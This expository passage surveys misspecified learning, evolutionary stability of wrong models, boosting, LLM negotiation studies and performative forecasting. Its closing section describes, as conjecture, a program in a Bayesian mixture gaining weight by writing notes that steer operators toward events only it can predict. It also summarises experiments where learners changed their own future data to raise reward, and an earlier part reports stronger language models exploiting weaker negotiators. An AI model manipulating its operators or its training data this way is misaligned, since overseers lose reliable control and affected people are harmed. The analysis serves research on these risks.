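Two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Selling an extra unit earns a firm the price of that unit but lowers the price of every other unit it sells. Each firm therefore chooses the output at which the price equals its output multiplied by the amount it thinks each unit lowers the price. The true amount is 1. If both firms know this, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

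Now suppose one firm is convinced that each unit lowers the price by only ½, so it models the price as β − ½ × (total output) and fits β to the prices it sees. This firm expands until the price is half its own output, while its rival, whose model is correct, produces an amount equal to the price. As a result, the mistaken firm produces 6 and earns 18, while its rival produces 3 and earns 9, at a price of 3. The mistaken firm can't detect its error from the prices it sees, because its model with β = 7.5 predicts a price of exactly 3.

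The mistaken firm gains only because its rival cuts output from 4 to 3. If the rival stayed at 4, the price would be 2 and the mistaken firm would earn 12, less than the 16 it earns with a correct belief. The rival must see or expect an output of 6 and adapt to it, but it doesn't have to know what the firm believes. If both firms produce 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

The error must also lead the rival to respond in a way that helps the learner. A firm that thinks each unit lowers the price by 2 produces only 2.4 units, so its rival expands to 4.8, and the firm earns 11.52.

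Finally, the error has to last. Suppose the firm's class contains both slopes, ½ and 1, with any β. At a total output of 9, the two slopes fit equally well. But if total output rises to 10 for a while, the slope of ½ predicts a price of 2.5, and the firm sees a price of 2, as the true slope of 1 predicts. It then adopts the true slope and cuts its output to 4. A firm whose class contains only the slope of ½ can adjust β but not the slope, so it soon returns to an output of 6. The firm therefore earns 18 with the poorer class and 16 with the richer one, even with unlimited data.

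### Competition between models

He and Libgober (*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, 2020, revised 2025) study such errors in a population. Their "model" is a set of possible beliefs, so it corresponds to a hypothesis class. Players from two groups with different models meet in random pairs. Each player adopts the belief in her model that best fits the results of all her games, then plays what that belief implies is best against each group. A group's fitness is its average actual payoff. A resident model is fragile if a small group of entrants with another model earns strictly more than the residents in every equilibrium.

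If a player's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, a correct model does at least as well as any other in the long run, though *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, the 2022 version of the paper, notes that this can fail when the data do not identify the truth. For example, a lender whose class allows a town's borrowers to be either good or bad may start out pessimistic, never lend there and so never find out that the borrowers are good. A lender whose class excludes the pessimistic belief would lend and profit.

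In games, misspecified entrants can do strictly better. He and Libgober construct an entrant with an "illusion of control", who believes that results depend only on her own action. In the duopoly, she thinks the price is 6 − a/2, where a is her own output. This is the price if a correctly specified rival adjusts fully to a, so she produces 6, as a firm that moved first would.

The entrants' advantage comes from excluding the truth, and adding hypotheses to a correct model isn't enough to produce it. He and Libgober show that when players observe each other's strategies, a correct model is never fragile against a larger class that contains it. In at least one equilibrium, entrants with the larger class learn the truth and earn the same as the residents.

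The advantage also depends on players being able to tell which group an opponent belongs to. If they can't, everyone faces the same mix of opponents, and a correct player has the best reply to it. With a single game and observable strategies, no entrant can then earn more than the correct residents.

#### Entrants that still learn

An entrant with one fixed belief cannot adjust to different games. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, each with three actions and a chance to win a prize. Players with correct beliefs win 30% of the time in the first game and 40% in the second, an average of 35%. No entrant with a single fixed belief can average more than 32.5%. But an entrant with two illusion-of-control beliefs, one suited to each game, learns from her results which one fits. She wins 30% of the time in the first game and 50% in the second, an average of 40%.

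They prove more generally that, under conditions that let players tell the games apart from their results, correct residents are fragile against some such entrant unless they already earn as much in every game as a first mover would. Under a second condition, the games differ enough that some mixture of them prevents any single fixed belief from displacing the residents. The most successful entrant in the example therefore has a richer class than a dogmatist, although both classes exclude the truth.

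Learning can reverse which errors increase a firm's profits. In a duopoly from the 2022 version, each firm has private information about demand, and some firms misjudge how closely their rival's information resembles their own. If they also have to learn how strongly output affects the price, those that overestimate the resemblance earn more than firms that judge it correctly, and those that underestimate it earn less. If they already know how output affects the price, the ranking reverses.

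#### Success when rare and when common

Firms that always produce 6 earn more than correct firms only while they make up less than 2/11 of the population, or about 18%. If p is their share, each earns 18 against a correct firm and nothing against another firm that always produces 6, for an average of 18(1 − p). Correct firms earn 16 against each other and 9 against firms that always produce 6, for an average of 16(1 − p) + 9p.

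An entrant that learns can instead fail when rare and succeed when common. In He and Libgober's investment game, two players each invest 1 or 2 units, the return per unit rises with their total investment, and investing the second unit costs extra. If the return per unit equals the total investment and the extra cost is 5.5, each player earns 2 when both invest 1 and 2.5 when both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that player earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. Correct players therefore always invest 1.

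The misspecified players think the return per unit is b × (total investment) − 6 and fit b to the data. When they are rare, they mostly meet correct players, infer that b is 3, and invest 2 with everyone. Once they are common, they learn mainly from each other and infer that b is 2.5, so they invest 2 with each other but only 1 with correct players.

| Match | Payoff when most are correct | Payoff when most are misspecified |
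|---|---|---|
| correct player meets correct | 2 | 2 |
| correct player meets misspecified | 3 | 2 |
| misspecified player meets correct | 0.5 | 2 |
| misspecified player meets misspecified | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When most players are correct, a correct player does better against either type of opponent. But if the misspecified players become the majority, they earn about 2.5 and correct players earn 2. He and Libgober prove that this reversal cannot happen between two fixed beliefs.

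### Coarse reasoning in the centipede game

In a ten-move centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Each time someone continues, the joint payoff grows by 2, but if the opponent stops at the next move, the player who continued gets 4 less than if she had stopped. The player with the last move does best to stop, so the other player should stop one move earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so two players who reason correctly stop at the first move and get nothing.

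He and Libgober compare them with players who assume that an opponent stops with the same probability at every move. These players' hypothesis class is a subset of the correct one, which allows a different probability at each move.

A coarse reasoner who moves first sees her opponents continue four times and then stop at their fifth and last move. She concludes that they stop at any given move 20% of the time. At her last move she can get 8 by stopping, but she expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 from continuing. She continues, the opponent stops, and she gets 4, which is still more than she would get by stopping at the start.

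| Average payoff to | against a correct player | against a coarse reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| a correct player | 0 | 11 |
| a coarse reasoner | 6 | 9 |

The poorer class earns 6 among correct players, where the richer class earns nothing, but the richer class does better among coarse reasoners because its members know when to stop. Both groups earn 8.25 when 75% of the population reasons coarsely. In general, He and Libgober find that the stable share of coarse reasoners is 1 − ℓ/(g(K − 2)), where K is the number of moves, g is the growth in the joint payoff and ℓ is the loss from continuing just before the opponent stops.

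This calculation uses the equilibrium in which play continues longest. In some other equilibria, coarse reasoners stop at once and never learn how their opponents would have played. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the player who stops takes everything and the other gets nothing, correct players earn more in the corresponding equilibrium, whatever each group's share of the population.

### Limits that invite exploitation

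A rival may exploit a learner's limitation rather than accommodate it. *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* (Cho and Libgober, 2021) studies an algorithm that recommends actions by fitting a rule to past data. A strategic party, such as a seller, commits to a strategy, foreseeing how the algorithm will fit that rule. The paper builds on a 1993 result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein about buyers who can use only a single cut-off price. A seller can randomise prices so that these buyers make the wrong decision at some of them.

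The following invented figures show what a single cut-off misses.

| Price | Share of offers | Buyer's gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | −1 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 |

A fully rational buyer buys at 1 and 3 but not at 2, and gains 0.7 per offer on average. A buyer with one cut-off must either accept the bad offer at 2 or miss a good one, so it gains at most 0.4.

Adding rules with two cut-offs would solve this case. But Cho and Libgober warn that richer classes are harder to fit, and that a seller with a slightly more elaborate strategy might still exploit a richer class. They propose adaptive boosting, which repeatedly fits a simple rule, giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier rules got wrong, and then combines the rules in a weighted vote. Here three simple rules are enough: buy only at 1, buy only at 3, and always buy. Their majority vote is to buy at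 1 and 3 and refuse at 2.

Boosting requires weak learnability, meaning that for any weighting of the cases, some rule in the class beats random guessing by at least a fixed margin. The three rules meet this condition because two of them are right at each price, so under any weighting at least one rule is right on at least two-thirds of the total weight. Cho and Libgober prove that under weak learnability the algorithm's replies become approximately rational, even though it must infer the right decision from noisy results and has no information about the seller's objective.

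The learner still fits only simple rules, but it can combine them to form a much richer set. This removes the weakness that the seller exploited, just as low swap regret limits an opponent who manipulates a learning algorithm. The richer set doesn't guarantee the learner a high payoff, however. In Rubinstein's market, a rational buyer buys only low-quality goods, at a price equal to their value, and so gains nothing.

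### Ability in measured negotiations

These theoretical models show that ability can hurt in principle, and experiments with language models give some evidence of its effect in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 language models play over 5,000 games in which they divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured ability mainly by each model's LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

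More capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. The stronger agents benefited from their strength, which is evidence against the idea that weakness is generally an advantage. But their opponents were harmed, so choosing a stronger agent didn't necessarily benefit both sides.

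Differences in ability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games, and giving models more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve their results. Another version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that greater ability no longer has a steady effect when competition is intense. An undergraduate thesis with the same title (2026) found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating accords. In the funding game, the main difficulty was coordination when money was scarce.

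General ability is also an imperfect measure of bargaining skill. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger general models, including GPT-5.4. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that a model's provider was a better predictor of who gained from a deal than the model's capability rank.

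Liang and Xu's results also suggest that commitment matters. How patient the agents were instructed to be had the strongest influence on how they divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. A user can choose this setting regardless of how much delay actually hurts her. More patience was not always better, because the best setting depended on the model and its role in the negotiation.

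A limitation can't help a learner by changing its opponent's behaviour if the opponent doesn't respond to it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models could usually state what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge over several turns. Opening offers and small local concessions influenced the results more. Such an opponent might not accommodate a stubborn rival even after recognising that it is stubborn.

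A strong model and a weak one differ in training, behavior and knowledge, and the strong one may not be able to reproduce everything the weak one does, so comparing them doesn't compare nested classes. Liang and Xu come closer to a nested comparison by restricting agents to numeric offers, with no other messages. The restriction shifted the surplus in different directions for different providers, so the result doesn't support a general rule about whether fewer options help.

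### Better predictors at every firm

Greater ability can also harm people outside the competition. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) study competing firms that each try to win as many users as possible by predicting what each user needs. Each user goes to a firm that predicts correctly for her, if there is one.

Suppose three firms compete for users, 60% of whom need answer 1 and 40% of whom need answer 0. If the firms know nothing else about the users, two offer answer 1 and the third offers 0. The third firm gets 40% of the market, more than the one-third share it would get by copying the others. No single firm can get its error rate below 40%, but every user can find a firm with the right answer, so the users' overall error rate is zero.

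Now all three firms learn which of two equally large groups each user belongs to. In the first group 40% need answer 1, and in the second 80% do. A single firm's best error rate falls to 30%. The firms still offer both answers to the first group. But in the second group, a firm that offered 0 would win only 20% of users, less than a third, so all three offer 1. The 20% of that group who need 0, a tenth of all users, can no longer find a correct prediction.

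Jagadeesan and colleagues derive a general formula for users' overall error rate when there are two possible answers. Let α(x) be the lowest error rate that a single firm can reach on users with features x. With m equally attractive firms, the overall error rate is the average of α(x) over all users, with α(x) counted as zero wherever it is not below 1/m. This is because at least one firm gains by serving the minority when α(x) is above 1/m, while all firms offer the majority answer when it is below. Better features can therefore leave a group's minority with no firm serving it, where previously the whole group was served.

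They also simulated competition between simple classifiers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, using features from five pretrained networks. As the features improved, a single classifier's error fell, but users' error under competition did not fall along with it. Because the users and firms were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real competition has this effect.

The extra features give each firm more possible rules, but every firm gets them at once, and the loss that rises is the users'. The firms' market shares always add up to one, so on average the firms neither gain nor lose. With only two firms, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and a firm that alone received better features could not end up with a smaller share at equilibrium. Handina and Mazumdar's constructed games test nested classes more directly, because only the learner's class grows and the loss measured is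 the learner's own.

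## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When people react to a learner's forecasts, adding hypotheses to its class may not give it a correct description of how they react. If the learner forecasts with a Bayesian mixture, each added hypothesis changes the forecasts and therefore the outcomes, so a hypothesis that was right before it was added may no longer be right. The mixture predicts almost as well as any hypothesis it contains, so with enough data it should find the right one if the class still includes it.

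### Visitors who do the opposite

Every morning a town publishes a forecast of the probability that its beach car park will fill. Everyone goes if the forecast is below ½, and everyone stays away otherwise. The car park therefore fills exactly when the forecast is below ½, so every forecast misses the outcome by at least ½ and has a squared error of at least ¼.

In the table below, the town starts with one hypothesis, A, which gives a 30% chance every day. It then twice adds a hypothesis that predicts exactly the sequence of outcomes its previous class led to. All hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the town publishes the weighted average of their forecasts.

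| Hypotheses in the class | Forecasts, days 1 to 4 | Outcomes (1 = full) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| A and B (full every day) | 0.65, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| A, B and C (full every day except the first) | 0.43, 0.84, 0.30, 0.30 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

B fits the outcomes in the first row perfectly, but adding it to the class raises the first forecast to 0.65, so people stay away and B is wrong. C fits the second row, but adding it lowers the first forecast below ½, and the car park fills up. Further additions fail in the same way because visitors react to the published number, whichever class it came from.

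The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of reasoning, called a diagonal argument, in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for learning from evidence. The statistician Philip Dawid described the source with the cut-off at ½ in 1985. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives a version in which the forecast affects only the event's probability. If the forecast p is at most ½, the probability is p + ½, and if p is higher, the probability is 1 − p, so no forecast matches the probability it produces. For example, a forecast of 0.3 leads to a probability of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to a probability of 0.3.

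### What the diagonal argument proves

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. A universal learning method should eventually predict every pattern a computer program can generate, and a program should be able to carry out the method. No method meets both. For any computable method, we can write a program that runs the method on the outcomes so far and then outputs an outcome that the method gives a probability of at most ½. The method never learns the pattern this program generates.

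A mixture of all computable hypotheses meets the first requirement but not the second, because no program can compute this mixture and it therefore lies outside its own class (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin's approach uses a wider class of hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and this class does contain a universal mixture. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and a forecaster who approximates both from below can't tell whether the current ratio is too high or too low. A forecaster with a deadline must stop approximating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the published forecasts are computable and the diagonal argument applies to them.

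In the table, every class ends up forecasting 0.30 each day, with a squared error of 0.49, so the argument doesn't show that a larger class does worse. The outcomes are still predictable, since someone who worked out the town's forecasts in advance could privately predict every one. Visitors who know the town's method and can run it themselves can react to the forecasts without seeing them.

Carnap objected that a learning method need not detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought scientists could discover it. On his account, they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and he thought this method escaped the diagonal argument. Sterkenburg replies that this works only if someone proposes the right hypothesis. A specific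 method must include a rule for which hypotheses to propose and in what order, and it then faces the same problem as Carnap's.

A similar difficulty arises when two players try to learn each other's strategies. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many repeated games, the players can't learn to predict each other while also playing best responses from among the strategies they consider. His theorem assumes that each player can learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in a certain set. It also assumes that the two players' sets are similar and include simple variations on their members. If one player's set grows to include the opponent's best response, her own best response may change to a strategy outside the opponent's set. The theorem doesn't show that every learning process fails to reach an equilibrium.

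### Forecasting at random

Calibration is a weaker goal than predicting each outcome. Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other forecast value. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, whereas every deterministic forecaster fails on some sequence.

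*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes a game in which the forecaster first chooses how likely it is to announce each possible forecast. The source may use these probabilities and the whole history, but it must fix the chance of the event before the forecaster draws a forecast. If the source could react to the drawn forecast, it could make the event happen exactly when that forecast was below ½, and randomising would not help.

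Gupta and Ramdas build on a method that Dean Foster published in 1999. The forecaster chooses from a fixed grid of forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and records how often the event followed each one. If one of these frequencies is close enough to its forecast, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, it looks for two neighbouring forecasts where the event has happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because the event can't happen too rarely after the lowest forecast or too often after the highest.

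Foster's forecaster then chooses one of the two forecasts at random. If the event happens, the chosen forecast's record improves if it was the higher one and worsens if it was the lower. If the event doesn't happen, these effects are reversed. A source that can't see the random choice therefore can't keep worsening both records.

Calibration error beyond the grid's tolerance shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate. They also propose a version without randomness, in which the forecaster announces both neighbouring values and is scored on the one closer to the outcome. With m grid points, this version's error beyond the tolerance is at most m/T, or 0.01 after 1,000 rounds with ten points.

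The town's visitors read the forecast before they decide, so they do see the draw. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call such forecasts leaky and construct a deterministic method that guarantees a weaker form of calibration, smooth calibration, against any source. Smooth calibration pools days with nearly equal forecasts. For example, the town could publish 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The car park would be empty on odd days and full on even days, so it would fill up on half of the pooled days, which matches the forecast of about 50%.

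Calibration is a poor measure of how useful forecasts are. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their squared errors are 0 and 0.25. The town's forecasts of its visitors can come close to an error of 0.25, and no published forecast can do better.

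Calibration can also help players who can't learn each other's full strategies. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) show that if two players each make calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and play the best immediate response, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria in the long run. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which neither player, knowing the pattern and her own assigned move, would gain by switching to another move. With smooth calibration, Foster and Hart obtain the stronger result that play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all periods.

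### Forecasts that come true

The town has no correct forecast because its visitors' behaviour jumps at ½. Suppose instead that the probability r(p) of a full car park changes continuously with the forecast p. Then r(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. That forecast comes true. For example, if

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p,

solving r(p) = p gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625.

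Grunberg and Modigliani made this argument for public economic predictions in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made it for election polls the same year. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. But if only a few people are involved, the share who act changes in steps, so there may be no exactly correct forecast of that share.

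*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that calculating the correct forecast requires a full model of how people respond, including how far they believe the forecast. If they respond only half as strongly, so that r(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p, the correct forecast is about 0.69, and a forecast of 0.5625 would lead to a probability of 0.73. In this example, the town can find the correct forecast without knowing the formula by repeatedly publishing the last frequency it observed. With the original response, its forecasts would go from 0.9 to 0.36, 0.68 and 0.49, and then approach 0.5625.

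Trials may mislead a forecaster who tests predictions on only part of the population. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them fail. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

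Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find calibrated forecasts for individuals when the response is unknown and may even jump. The forecasts may affect people's outcomes but not their features. A collection C of tests checks for errors that depend on a person's features and forecast. Perdomo runs an online calibration algorithm on n people in turn and converts its forecasts into a single randomised predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most about

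Regret(n)/n + √( (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where Regret(n) is the online algorithm's largest total error on any test. With 1,000 tests, 10,000 people and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.03. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because the tests need not distinguish a forecast just below ½ from one just above it.

A calibrated predictor can still be a bad choice. Perdomo shows that a predictor that passes the tests corresponding to a class of models is performatively stable with respect to that class, meaning that no model in the class fits the data produced under that predictor better. But when the data reacts in certain ways, a predictor can pass a very broad range of tests and still have a performative risk (its expected loss on the data it gives rise to) at least as high as that of every model in the class.

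### Hypotheses that leave something open

A learner may not need to predict everything the source does. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is a set of possible environments rather than a single one. For example, one hypothesis could be that the car park always fills up at weekends, with any behaviour allowed on weekdays, including reactions to the forecast. The learner judges a policy by its expected loss in the worst environment in the set, without assigning probabilities to the environments.

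For a learnable class, the theory guarantees that if the true environment belongs to one of these sets, a learner that runs for long enough will have an average loss at most slightly above the lowest achievable worst-case loss for that set. Suppose the visitors do the opposite of the forecast on weekdays and always come at weekends. Forecasting 1 at weekends and ½ on weekdays guarantees an average squared error of 0.25 × 5/7, or about 0.18. An infra-Bayesian learner could approach this figure without any hypothesis that predicts the weekday visitors.

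Ordinary guarantees don't cover environments outside the class. Suppose a learner's class contains only coins of unknown bias, and the learner plays a bad action as long as the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. With any coin, it plays the bad action only about twice on average, so it has low regret for the whole class. But if the source always alternates, the learner will play the bad action forever.

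The infra-Bayesian guarantees proved so far are fairly weak, because a learner can meet them while taking needless losses when events turn out better than the worst case. Suppose each bad observation adds a loss of 1, each good one adds nothing, and touching a hot stove adds 0.1. If the learner's hypothesis doesn't constrain the observations, the guarantee only limits its average loss to about 1 per round. If half the observations turn out to be good, the learner could touch the stove after every good one and average a loss of 0.55, well within the guarantee.

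Defenders of the theory reply that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. But a rich enough class will always contain such hypotheses, and the learner may have to test them. Neither theory deals well with irreversible actions, such as a first move that an opponent never forgets.

### Choosing among forecasts that come true

Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The beach visitors are hermits, while customers who withdraw their money when they expect a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes a forecast, it can come true merely because the forecaster made it.

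Suppose that issuing a forecast of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for the probability of a bank run would make that the true probability. A correct forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the middle forecast and 0.09 for the other two. If a learner accounts for its influence, adding 0.1 and 0.9 to a class that contains only 0.5 lets it reduce its expected error from 0.25 to 0.09 by making the outcome more predictable. Its loss is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, although a run is nine times as likely under the second, because the loss doesn't include the harm to the bank's customers.

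A learner that only refits can also end up at an extreme forecast. If, near 0.5, the probability changes by more than the forecast does, refitting drives the forecast away from 0.5, as it drove the rent website's estimates up to their limit.

As with the biased coin in the discussion of retraining, the forecast with the lowest expected error need not come true. If r(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, the only forecast that comes true is about 0.67, with an expected squared error of 0.22, while a forecast of 1 has an error of only 0.10. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting her true belief, but this holds only if the report doesn't affect the event. For a continuous response with slope r′(p), a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 that minimises expected squared error satisfies

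r(p) − p = (½ − p)·r′(p).

It therefore matches the event's probability only if the forecast is ½ or the response is locally flat.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that when a forecast influences the event it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not accurate. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that is accurate once made. They also proved that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes.

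One rule that works for two outcomes pays e^(Kp)·(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp)·(1 − Kp) if it doesn't. With K = 100 and the response above, the best report is 0.69, which makes the event's probability 0.683. But the possible payments differ by more than forty orders of magnitude, so the rule would be hard to use.

### Hypotheses that gain weight by influencing data

A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture gains weight when it predicts better than the others, even if the mixture predicts worse. This could cause problems if hypotheses are programs that can affect the world. For example, each program might write notes to a log that the system's operators read. A program would gain weight if its notes led to events that only it could predict, but it would gain no advantage from notes that made events easier for every program to predict.

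Suppose 1,000 programs start with equal weight, and all correctly assign a 90% probability each day to an event that happens on 90% of days. The mixture's log loss is about 0.33 nats a day. One program's notes then lead the operators to change the probability to 70% on half of the days and 30% on the others, in an order that only this program can compute. Its loss rises to 0.61 nats a day, while the others' loss rises to at least 0.69, which they get by forecasting 50% every day. After about 84 days, this program has more than half of the total weight. The mixture's loss approaches 0.61 nats a day, whereas it would have stayed at 0.33 if the class had not included this program.

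The mixture bound still holds, because it compares all the programs on the altered events. The calculation follows from Bayes' rule, but whether real systems would behave like this is conjecture. The example assumes that a hypothesis can write notes, although in probability theory a hypothesis is just a statement. It also assumes that operators respond to a program with only 0.1% of the weight. Such a program could also influence events through people who act on the published forecasts. It is even less clear whether the argument applies to neural networks, because training usually adjusts one set of parameters rather than reweighting a fixed list of hypotheses.

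In experiments on a related problem, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied learners whose actions changed the data they would see later, although their training was meant to reward only immediate performance. In simple simulated environments, adding an outer training loop that copied the more successful learners could lead learners to change their future data in ways that increased their later reward. They reduced this effect by regularly moving learners between environments, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.
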